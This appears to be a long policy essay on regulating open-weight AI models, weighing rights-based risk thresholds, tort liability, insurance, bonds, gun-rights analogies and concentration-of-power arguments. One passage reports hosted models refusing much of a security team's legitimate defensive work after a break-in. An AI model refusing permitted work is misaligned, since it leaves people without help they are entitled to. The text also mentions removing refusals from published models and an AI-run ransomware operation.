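A theory of rights should specify which risks justify a prohibition and which do not. Nozick considers forbidding acts when the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity exceeds a certain limit. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the limit could not be higher than a penny of expected harm. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches that limit. A limit that low would forbid much of ordinary life, and Nozick finds no principled way to choose a higher one.

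In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) thinks Nozick's own argument can be answered but concludes for other reasons that a rights-based moral theory cannot handle risk satisfactorily. He notes that adding a right not to face more than a certain degree of risk does not help, because we would still have to say what degree. He also raises the case of several people who each stay below the limit but together put one person in great danger. If we judge each person's act separately, we may find nothing wrong, and the same happens with a million users of a dangerous model.

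Rothbard's rule has the same problem. *Libertarianism and Pollution* observes that if owners have an absolute right to control their land, shining even a very faint beam of light across it should count as an invasion. An essay on Econlib makes a similar point about the carbon dioxide people breathe onto one another. If Rothbard's defenders say that these invasions are too small to matter, they need a threshold as well.

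Legislators therefore have to consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how useful the activity is, and how heavily a restriction would burden the people it affects. This brings in the weighing of harms and benefits that natural-rights theories were meant to limit, and Warren fears that rights will end up as one more item in the calculation. But a legal limit can be somewhat arbitrary and still be worth setting. Nobody can prove that the speed limit outside a school should be 20 miles an hour rather than 25, but some limit is still justified because driving past at 90 is clearly too dangerous.

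### A lethal pathogen kept at home

Suppose a retired virologist keeps a sealed sample of a lethal, contagious virus in a locked freezer at home. She prepared it herself, has never had an accident and does not want to hurt anyone. Under the property argument, the state must leave her alone because she owns the freezer and the sample and has violated nobody's rights.

Rothbard's rule gives the same answer, since she has not begun an overt act. Waiting for one makes sense with a gun, because the victim or the police may have time to react when the attacker draws it. If the virus escapes, the first sign might be patients in a hospital weeks later, too late for self-defence to stop the outbreak. Warren's exception for imminent catastrophe does not apply while the sample stays in the freezer, though he might count storing it as one of the dangerous experiments he finds hard to classify.

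Nozick's approach would allow a ban. A fire, a burglary or a mistake could release the virus even if the virologist never chose to do wrong. Suppose the chance of a release is one in 100,000 each year, and a release would kill a million people on average. Her hobby then causes ten expected deaths a year. Road accidents in the United States kill about 40,000 people a year, or one for about every 6,000 licensed drivers, so she is roughly 60,000 times as dangerous as an average driver. She could never compensate the victims, and her neighbours would have good reason to be afraid. She would also lose little from a ban, because any useful research could continue in a secure laboratory.

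Most people would probably support the ban, and American law already makes it a crime to possess certain dangerous pathogens without registering. If the ban is justified, the state may sometimes restrict possession before anyone's rights have been violated, and the property argument fails as an absolute rule. It could still succeed as a presumption that owners may keep what they have unless the state shows that the danger is serious.

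The case for restricting a model on a home computer is weaker than the case for restricting the virologist's virus sample, particularly when the owner keeps the model private. The weights cannot leak into the air and infect people, so someone would have to choose to misuse them. That person would also need materials and laboratory skills, while the sample is already a finished pathogen. A model also has many ordinary uses, so a ban would disadvantage far more people.

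They matter less if the model is very capable and anyone can download it. If the virologist instead published plans for a cheap machine that makes any virus its user names, Nozick's reasoning about bank alarms would protect her, because the machine is harmless until someone decides to misuse it. But if a million people built one, the chance that someone would eventually misuse it could be high, and each owner's good intentions would not reduce the danger from the others. It seems unreasonable to make the public wait until that happens. The models in the laboratory trial were far less capable than such a machine.

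## Liability and insurance as alternatives to prohibition

Even where the state may restrict a dangerous activity, it can often choose a milder measure. With AI, it could let people publish and run any model but make whoever creates a risk pay for the resulting harm. Supporters of free markets like this approach because nobody has to decide in advance who may use which models. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows its own models better than a regulator does. If publishing a model would earn the company $2 billion and cause $1 billion of harm on average, it could publish the model and cover the damage. If the model would instead earn $1 billion and cause $2 billion of harm, the company would make it safer or withhold it.

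The law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to AI in his essay *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He proposes relying mainly on tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, people pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. American law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to apply it to developing the most advanced AI too. In a negligence case over a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly under negligence, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether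 it should have released the model at all. Nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still release something very dangerous.

Ramakrishnan (2026) replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts can find the release itself negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because it lets courts consider a model's benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid this, but he doubts that courts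 could draw the line clearly, for instance between finding flaws in simple code and in sophisticated code.

### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

Both rules work less well when a developer could not pay for the harm. Economists call a person or company in this position judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident as if it cost $30,000, because a court can take no more than that.

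Suppose that publishing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A start-up worth $10 million has an expected loss of just $10,000. Neither has a financial reason to care whether the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion or $5 trillion in harm.

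Ramakrishnan gives another example, in which a developer with $5 billion chooses between safety programmes that reduce the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table show each programme's cost plus the expected harm, and its cost plus the expected payment under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
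|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer saves money by choosing the basic one. A negligence rule can do better. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. Shavell proved more generally that negligence can secure proper care from people too poor for strict liability to do so. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, this developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Courts would also have to know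 which programme was reasonable, a judgement the free-market case was supposed to leave to developers.

### Insurance, bonds and nuclear power

Governments commonly require motorists to insure against injuring others, and could require the same of AI developers. Handfield argues in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* that even Nozick's theory of rights may permit compulsory motor insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, or half the expected harm. Full cover for the trillion-dollar risk would cost at least $1 billion, so the developer would publish only if the release was worth that much to it.

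Insurance encourages precautions only if insurers can observe them and charge careful customers less. Otherwise it weakens the incentive to take care, since the insurer will pay for the harm. An insurer could inspect a developer's tests, and with a hosted model it could also check how well the developer monitors users. But it could not see what people do with published weights, so it would have to set the premium from what it knew before release.

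Insurers also need to estimate how likely and how large a loss is. They have records of millions of car crashes, but no past claims from which to estimate how often a model will help someone start a pandemic. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose compulsory cover that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. This would spare most developers of harmless models, but regulators would have to estimate the most harm each model could do.

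Some insurers are already limiting their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Developers whose policies include these clauses are still liable for such harm, but may have to buy separate cover or go without. A developer that faces no liability has little reason to buy insurance, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably will not work without liability.

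Even a willing insurer can run out of money. At $10 million a life, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, and Weil thinks a death toll that large would exhaust any plausible policy. If insurers covered at most $100 billion of the trillion-dollar risk, the developer would pay about $100 million for the cover, only a tenth of the expected harm.

A developer could deposit money as a bond before releasing a model and lose it if the model causes harm. Victims could then collect even if the developer had gone bankrupt or hidden its assets. Companies do structure themselves to avoid paying damages. For example, some New York taxi owners split their fleets among many tiny companies so that an injured pedestrian could sue only one of them. But a $1 billion bond would cover only 0.1% of a $1 trillion harm. If the model's weights were open, the bond might also have to stay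 locked up indefinitely, because people could keep misusing the model.

Bonds resemble the minimum asset requirements that Shavell analyses, which exclude people who lack the money even when their activity would do more good than harm. A university laboratory might be unable to afford a bond that a large company would hardly notice, in which case the bond requirement would amount to a prohibition for the laboratory.

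**Nuclear liability.** The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has since amended, requires American reactor operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. In 2024 about $16 billion was available from these sources, and the Act caps liability at roughly that amount. Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because operators have no financial reason to worry about harm above it. If the same cap applied to an AI developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the developer's expected liability would fall from $1 billion to $16 million.

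The nuclear scheme also depends on detailed safety rules and a small number of known operators. Large AI companies could set up a similar fund, but it would be hard to collect contributions from a volunteer project or a developer abroad.

### Paying for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages, which are payments beyond what is needed to compensate the victim, to charge developers for the uninsurable part of a risk before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would charge the developer for having taken the larger risk. For example, a criminal might use a model to cut off one hospital's power by a method that could have disabled a whole region's grid.

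In the trillion-dollar example, the developer could pay at most $50 billion after the catastrophe. The remaining $950 billion represents an expected loss of $950 million. If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, the release has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, and punitive damages of $9.5 billion for that near miss would cover the expected loss. If near misses are only ten times as common, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer could not pay. The scheme can therefore charge this developer in full only if there are at least about 20 near misses for every catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to consider approving models in advance, as they do with drugs.

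Weil's scheme would have courts collect damages before a catastrophe, so it does not depend on their surviving one. But somebody must first suffer a harm and sue. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attacks were near misses in the ordinary sense, but they caused no known casualties, so there might have been nobody to bring a case. Cyberattacks cause many more small harms, which makes the scheme more promising for cyber misuse than for biological misuse.

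Judges would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss caused $1 million in damage, an award of $9.5 billion would be 9,500 times the compensation. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation and might still face a constitutional challenge.

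Developers might also work to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He answers that the size of an award should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also tend to prevent the large one. Ramakrishnan raises the broader problem that any liability can discourage a developer from investigating its models' dangers, because victims could use the results in court.

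### Who pays when someone misuses an open model?

A small actor could almost never pay for a catastrophe, and someone willing to die in an attack will not fear a lawsuit or even prison. Victims would have to seek compensation from somebody else. Shavell finds that holding another party liable works best when that party has money and can control the conduct of the person who causes the harm, as an employer can. A company that hosts a model has some control over its users, while a developer that publishes weights has almost none, though it chooses whether to publish.

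*Responsibility follows control* suggests dividing responsibility according to the choices each party makes. Model developers would answer for training and release, companies that build products for how they deploy a model, and users for deliberate misuse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university may be liable if a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, but he sees no reason to blame the original developer unless it had grounds to expect carelessness.

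If the original developer publishes a model with dangerous knowledge and someone merely removes the refusals, the developer has a weaker excuse, because developers know that people do this. Holding the developer responsible would make much less sense if someone else trained the dangerous knowledge into a previously harmless model. A rule that distinguished these cases would reward developers for leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

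Victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used. A company that hosts a model may have records of its use, but the developer has no record of how a private copy is used. As Ramakrishnan points out, this gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, since publishing makes them harder to sue. Under a negligence rule, a court could at least count the riskier form of release against the developer.

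Even a victim with proof may be unable to collect damages. A volunteer project may have no money, and Weil accepts that it may be hard to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Governments could also seek a domestic defendant, as in a draft US order on liability for hosting Chinese models. Without such measures, liability would fall mainly on large domestic companies, which might stop publishing weights while foreign developers continued.

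**The effect on free software.** A developer that gives a model away keeps little of the benefit, but strict liability would make it pay for all the harm. Suppose a free model is worth $3 billion to its users, causes $1 billion of expected harm and earns its developer $100 million. Publishing it would do $2 billion more good than harm, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $900 million. Weil proposes that governments subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could identify which capabilities deserve support, and notes that fear of lawsuits has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

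Completely exempting free models from liability is also hard to defend. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such an exemption to the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for injuries they cause, and argues that developers of open-source AI owe the same reasonable care as anyone else. Free-software licences usually disclaim liability, but the victim of an attack never agreed to the licence. A duty of reasonable care would threaten volunteers less than strict liability, although the cost of defending a lawsuit could still deter them from publishing.

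In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot is a product. American product liability can apply without proof of negligence, but it covers only products that someone sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks it would almost certainly not apply to weights that a developer published without a commercial motive. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

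The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market can also become liable as its manufacturer. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate AI liability proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault.

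None of these measures guarantees that a liable developer could pay for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that liability is not enough by itself, and that government bodies or independent experts should check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

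## Self-defence and the comparison with guns

Damages and insurance pay people after an attack, but most people would rather prevent it. Some supporters of wide access therefore think individuals should be free to own powerful AI for protection, as many Americans own guns. The gun-rights group Open Source Defense makes this comparison in *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*. The group thinks the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects a right to keep and bear arms, suits AI better than the usual free-speech arguments, because it rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands and that the benefits will take care of the harms.

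### Huemer's case for gun ownership

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, offers a more careful argument:

- People have a very strong right to defend themselves.
- A gun ban seriously violates that right, because it takes away many people's most effective means of defence.
- The state may violate so strong a right only to prevent many times more harm than the violation causes.
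- A gun ban would not prevent that much more harm.

Huemer supports the claim about gun bans with an example. A killer breaks into a house, and the victim reaches for a gun beside the bed. Someone else in the house grabs the gun and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Most people would say the person who took the gun did something close to murder. Huemer thinks a government that confiscates guns does much the same to everyone who would have used one to survive an attack. The government can't know who those people will be, but he doesn't think this excuses it, just as someone who ties up a family where wolves roam isn't excused by not knowing which of them the wolves will eat.

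To show how much harm a ban must prevent to be justified, Huemer imagines a judge who could stop a deadly riot by convicting an innocent defendant. Most people think the judge should refuse, even though several people will die. If disarming a victim is about as bad as murder, a ban is also wrong even if it prevents slightly more deaths than it causes. But the right is not absolute. In a later essay, *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer accepts that a sheriff should frame an innocent person if that would somehow prevent a third world war.

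The evidence on guns is disputed. In 2003 Huemer cited a survey estimate that Americans used guns defensively 2.5 million times a year, about three times for every gun crime. Critics reply that a few false answers can badly distort such surveys. If one adult in 1,000 used a gun in self-defence last year, and one in 100 of the others wrongly said they had, a survey would find about eleven times the true number. In the later essay Huemer calls the evidence inconclusive and argues that this favours gun owners, because the state has to show a much greater benefit.

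The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, applies the argument to prisons. Prisoners live among violent people, and guards can't always reach them in time, but arming every prisoner would make them all less safe. McMahan concludes that the right to self-defence derives from a more basic right to physical security, so a ban that makes each person safer violates nobody's rights. Huemer replies that a gun ban would not make each person safer, because a woman whose violent ex-husband outweighs her by 70 pounds is worse off if neither of them can buy a gun.

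McMahan's argument may fit AI better than it fits guns. An engineered pandemic would threaten people who own private models along with everyone else. If a restriction lowered each person's annual chance of dying in such a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, people who gave up their models would be safer overall unless the models had reduced their other risks of death by more than that. A private model probably would not reduce those risks that much for most people, but it might for a dissident whom the police are hunting.

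### What a private model could repel

The person in Huemer's example took a gun that the victim already had. A company that doesn't release its model's weights takes nothing from anyone, and McMahan notes that gun-rights advocates do not usually ask the state to supply guns. A law that stops a willing developer from publishing weights, or makes people delete their copies, is closer to Huemer's example. Even that law seriously violates the right of self-defence only if people would use the model to repel serious attacks and could not defend themselves nearly as well with a hosted or weaker model.

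Home users face criminals who use AI to write convincing messages, imitate relatives' voices and break into computers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions the first documented case, in July 2026, of a language model carrying out an entire ransomware operation, in which an attacker locks a victim's files and demands payment. A defensive model could flag a suspicious message, look for signs of an intrusion or install security updates, so it would work more like a lock than a gun. A bank or email provider can do much of this for its customers, and a small model on a home computer can check messages without sending them to anyone. Fraud victims also usually lose money rather than their lives, so depriving someone of the best protection against fraud is much less serious than taking the gun in Huemer's example.

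Hosted models sometimes refuse to help defenders, and they refused much of the work when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff used a model they ran themselves instead. This case is the best real example of a defender needing its own copy of a model, but Hugging Face has security staff and powerful computers. Few households could run the model it used.

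A dissident facing a hostile government has a stronger reason to want a private copy of a model. It could help search a phone for spyware, or rewrite an essay to hide the author's style from the police. The provider of a hosted model might keep records that the government could demand or steal, and might stop serving the country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge for states that could lose access to closed ones, and the same reasoning applies to individuals.

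*The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposes a private mode for hosted AI in which not even the provider could see a user's information. This would solve the problem of records, but the provider could still withdraw the service. The provider would also be unable to monitor users for misuse.

A private copy is valuable because it helps the dissident avoid attention, and a model of modest ability may be enough for that. The copy would not stop the police from breaking down the dissident's door, and they might treat it as evidence of guilt.

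If an engineered virus were spreading through a town, residents could ask an AI model how to isolate the sick, but the model could not stop the virus, and a treatment would still have to come from laboratories and factories. Knowing how to make a dangerous virus would not protect the residents, because releasing another one would only make things worse.

### Attackers whom threats do not deter

A gun can protect its owner without being fired. Huemer notes that threatening a criminal is normally enough, and a burglar may avoid a house if the owner might be armed. The threat works because the burglar has to come in person and doesn't want to be killed.

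Online attackers can act from another country under a false name. Suppose a theft would bring in $5,000, and the thief considers getting caught as bad as losing $100,000. The threat of punishment deters the thief only if the chance of getting caught is above 5%. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it did not know which model had driven the attack. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI revealed its role five days later. If Hugging Face had wanted to retaliate before then, it would have had to guess the target. Attackers also often work through computers they have hijacked, so a victim who hacks back may damage another victim's machine.

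Retaliation deters even fewer of the people who might release a pathogen, since some would be willing to die and others would expect to remain anonymous. Punishing a culprit found weeks later would not stop the pathogen from spreading, and it would not legally be self-defence. *Trump DOJ Refuses to Rule Out Second Amendment Right to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) explains that California courts require the danger to exist when the defender fires.

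Good defences can also deter attackers by making an attack unlikely to succeed. A criminal who has to spend weeks on each victim will probably avoid a well-protected company. But automated attacks take so little effort that a criminal may try everyone, in which case defences protect people only by stopping the attacks.

### The private nuclear weapon

Mises Wire discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Freiman, in which a man builds an atomic bomb from materials he owns. The man can say, as gun owners do, that the weapon is his property and guards against tyranny. Freiman concludes that we should judge gun control by its costs and benefits rather than by rights. Anyone who defends a right to pistols but not to bombs has to explain the difference.

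The most obvious difference is scale, which Huemer can account for because he allows much greater harms to override the right. Many libertarians instead consider whether a weapon can be used against attackers without harming bystanders. Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, argues that a person can aim a rifle at a criminal alone, while a nuclear weapon kills indiscriminately. *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Weapon Control* permits bazookas under the same test because the user can confine the damage to the target.

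Libertarians still disagree about whether merely having a nuclear weapon wrongs anyone. Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, argue that owning a weapon is not an act of aggression just because other people feel threatened by it. Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, maintains that possessing a nuclear weapon itself violates rights. Fegley and Dominiak reject his answer in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2025).

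It also matters whether the victim needs the same kind of weapon as the attacker. A pistol can stop an armed robber, but a private nuclear bomb can't intercept a missile, so it protects its owner only if the attacker fears revenge.

These differences give separate answers for separate AI capabilities:

| Tool | Possible harm from one misuse | Can the user confine the harm to an attacker? | Does a defender need the same tool? |
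|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol | Several deaths | Usually | It often helps |
| Nuclear weapon | Destruction of a city | No | No |
| Model that detects fraud and spyware | Little | Seldom an issue | Yes |
| Model that finds and exploits software flaws | From one stolen account to a failed power grid | Sometimes | Often, to find the flaws first |
| Model that helps make contagious pathogens | A pandemic | No | Rarely, outside research laboratories |

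One model may have all three capabilities in the table, so AI as a whole can't be classed as more like a pistol or more like a bomb. Hacking is the hardest of the three to classify, because an intruder can target one company's computers, but self-copying malware may spread much further. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, aimed at Ukraine, also crippled businesses around the world. Happe and colleagues add that AI agents choose their own actions unpredictably, so even a careful operator may be unable to limit the damage.

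Huemer's standard would probably allow the state to restrict models that help people make pathogens. Suppose a restriction led to 100 deaths a year among people who would have protected themselves with such models, and "many times" means ten times. The restriction would then have to save 1,000 lives a year, which it would do if it lowered the annual chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 10,000. Nobody can measure that reduction reliably, but 100 deaths is a high estimate, since people could hardly ever use help with making pathogens to repel an attack.

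An American court might use a different test. According to *Trump DOJ Refuses to Rule Out Second Amendment Right to Nuclear Weapons*, the Justice Department has argued that the government may not ban a weapon in "common use" for lawful purposes, however dangerous it is. If courts counted AI models as arms, this test would protect even a dangerous model once enough people had downloaded it.

### "AI is a gun, not a nuke"

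In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (American Thinker, September 2023), Dean argues that nuclear weapons are safest with a few rational owners because any exchange would destroy both sides. Guns, in Dean's view, are safest when many people have them, since the best answer to a mass shooter is someone else with a gun. Dean puts intelligence in the same category as guns, because a defendant is at the prosecutor's mercy without a lawyer and having one restores the balance. Dean argues that open models could likewise let the public keep up with large companies, while regulation would leave a few companies in control of AI.

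Zuckerberg also uses the comparison with lawyers. He says that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. This comparison omits the judge, who lets each side reply before deciding the case, and the fact that neither side can win in court by killing the other. Dean's reasoning about nuclear weapons also counts against his own position if a model can help one person start a pandemic, because some of the model's many owners would not care whether they survived.

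In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, published on 31 July, Wroe (2026), a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, responds to Zuckerberg's earlier statements. He compares the plan to giving all 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones shoot better. In the version reprinted as Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he notes that strategists struggled to keep the Cold War stable with only two main players. Even if wide access eventually made everyone safer, it might do a great deal of damage first. He also rejects the choice between open access and domination by a few companies or a government, because elected governments can regulate access without keeping the technology for themselves.

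According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, Zuckerberg said in July that broad access could deal with cybersecurity but that governments and other institutions should coordinate on biological risks. Defenders can use a hacking model to find their own flaws but can't use a pathogen to stop a pathogen, so Wroe is wrong to take this exception as a sign that the strategy is unreliable for cyberattacks too. The exception does create a problem for open weights, because a developer that publishes a model for its cyber abilities also publishes any biological knowledge it contains, unless the developer removed that knowledge first.

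Meta's August essay proposes that AI companies keep reducing biological risks in their models and that governments control dangerous materials. Zuckerberg adds that policy should change if examples of harm emerge, but the first example could be a pandemic. He also wants the police and armed forces to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. This arrangement is closer to McMahan's prison guards than to Dean's armed citizens, since ordinary people would depend on the state for much of their protection.

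### A right to defensive tools

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette, in *Gun Control*, argues that the real choice is who may own which guns and under what conditions. The same approach to AI would let anyone own a model that detects fraud or spyware, only vetted people use one that finds new flaws in other people's software, and only approved laboratories use one that gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens. People would have a claim to reasonable means of defence, but not to every capability a developer can build.

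Critics object that software does not divide neatly into defensive and offensive tools. To fix a flaw, a defender must first find it and often show that an attacker could exploit it. Governments faced this problem in 2013, when they added "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and related technology. Happe and colleagues describe how the rules hindered both researchers who share information about flaws across borders and companies that pay outsiders to report them. The United States declined to adopt the rules as written, and governments later narrowed them.

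From the New World's *The Case For Open Source* extends the objection to AI in general and gives the example of nitroglycerine, which is both an explosive and a heart medicine. But governments regulate nitroglycerine differently depending on the quantity, the form and the buyer. Patients get small doses from a pharmacy, and companies that blast rock need a licence for explosives.

A company that hosts a model can set similar limits. It can let customers scan only systems they have shown they control, or give them a fix for a vulnerability without a working attack. It can't enforce these limits on a private copy. Requiring a person to approve each step would not help because, as Happe and colleagues point out, a malicious user can approve the attack. Protecting people's access to defensive cyber tools may therefore mean letting them own moderately capable models and offering the strongest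 ones only through a host.

A host also has to decide whom to approve. Spontaneous Order, an Indian publication, criticises the philosopher David DeGrazia's suggestion that only people with a special need should have guns, arguing that people can't predict when they will be attacked. Hugging Face had the same difficulty with AI, since it joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme only after the break-in. Providers could reduce the problem by approving hospitals, utilities and other likely targets in advance. A dissident could not safely ask their own government for approval, though a foreign provider or human-rights organisation might be able to vouch for them.

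Defence is easier to separate from attack in biology, at least for people outside research. A household can protect itself from a virus with masks, filters and vaccines, none of which requires access to a model that could help someone make a virus. Developers could leave the most dangerous biological information out of a public model's training data without making the model much worse at detecting fraud or finding spyware. Some vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, but they work in laboratories that a provider can check before granting access.

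## Wide access as a check on concentrated power

When a company or government agency decides who may use the strongest AI, it gains power over everyone who has to ask. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and might make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Many supporters of open models think this kind of power is more dangerous than misuse by small actors. They argue as follows:

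- Restricting access leaves the most powerful AI with a few companies and governments.
- People who hold that much power tend to abuse it, or their systems fail together.
- Rivals with comparable AI can restrain them.
- Wide access is therefore safer overall, even though some people will misuse it.

Unlike the property argument, the argument that wide access checks concentrated power depends on the consequences of that access. Someone who accepts it can admit that open weights might help a terrorist and still believe that a monopoly on AI would do more harm.

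### Howard's warning in 2023

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an early and influential version of this argument. It responds to a white paper, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. He concludes that a regulator that insists on such a guarantee will end up keeping the model itself from the public and allowing only a narrow service based on it.

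The company's staff would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build better models, so their lead would grow. Other people who wanted power would train their own models, steal a copy or get jobs where the models were kept. Howard expected society to divide into "haves", including organised criminals, and "have-nots", who had only the limited service. He thought a licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world.

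Howard argues that the proposed rules would be unnecessary but do only modest damage if AI stops improving, and would give a few people unprecedented control if it becomes the most powerful technology in history. But a model might be able to help someone start a pandemic long before it could help its owner dominate a country. In that case, withholding the weights could prevent a catastrophe without giving anybody decisive power.

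Some of Howard's forecasts now look wrong. He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. He also expected that volunteers could train large models by linking their gaming computers, which would make limits on computing power unenforceable, but the leading models still come from organisations with enormous data centres. He was right that open models would improve quickly. The best of them were clearly worse than GPT-4 when he wrote, and they now trail the best public models by about three months.

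### The case for openness in July 2026

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, makes a mostly economic case for open weights. Its signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but they oppose a ban and prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

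The worry about single points of failure is reasonable. If most of a country's hospitals used one hosted model, a bad update could disrupt them all on the same day. But open models can fail together too. If thousands of products use the same downloaded weights, a hidden flaw in those weights is in every product, and nobody can correct all the copies. Several independent developers protect against both kinds of failure, whether or not they publish their weights.

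Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, makes a more political case in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He thinks no company, government or AI should have "a monopoly on intelligence". Governments have often used threats to justify taking away people's freedoms, and he points out that some of those threats were real. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its mass surveillance. Barak believes the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He credits the survival of American democracy to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents, and wants similar checks on AI.

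In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes a recent abuse of the kind these writers fear. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make it. The result was not catastrophic, but the case shows that a company hosting a model can secretly treat some customers worse than others, which it could not do to people running their own copies.

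Konwinski does not want "openness at all costs", and he accepts that advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, where university scientists could work with the most advanced models and enough computing power to study them. The commons would weaken AI companies' control over research and would not require giving everyone the models' weights.

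### Commercial interests on both sides

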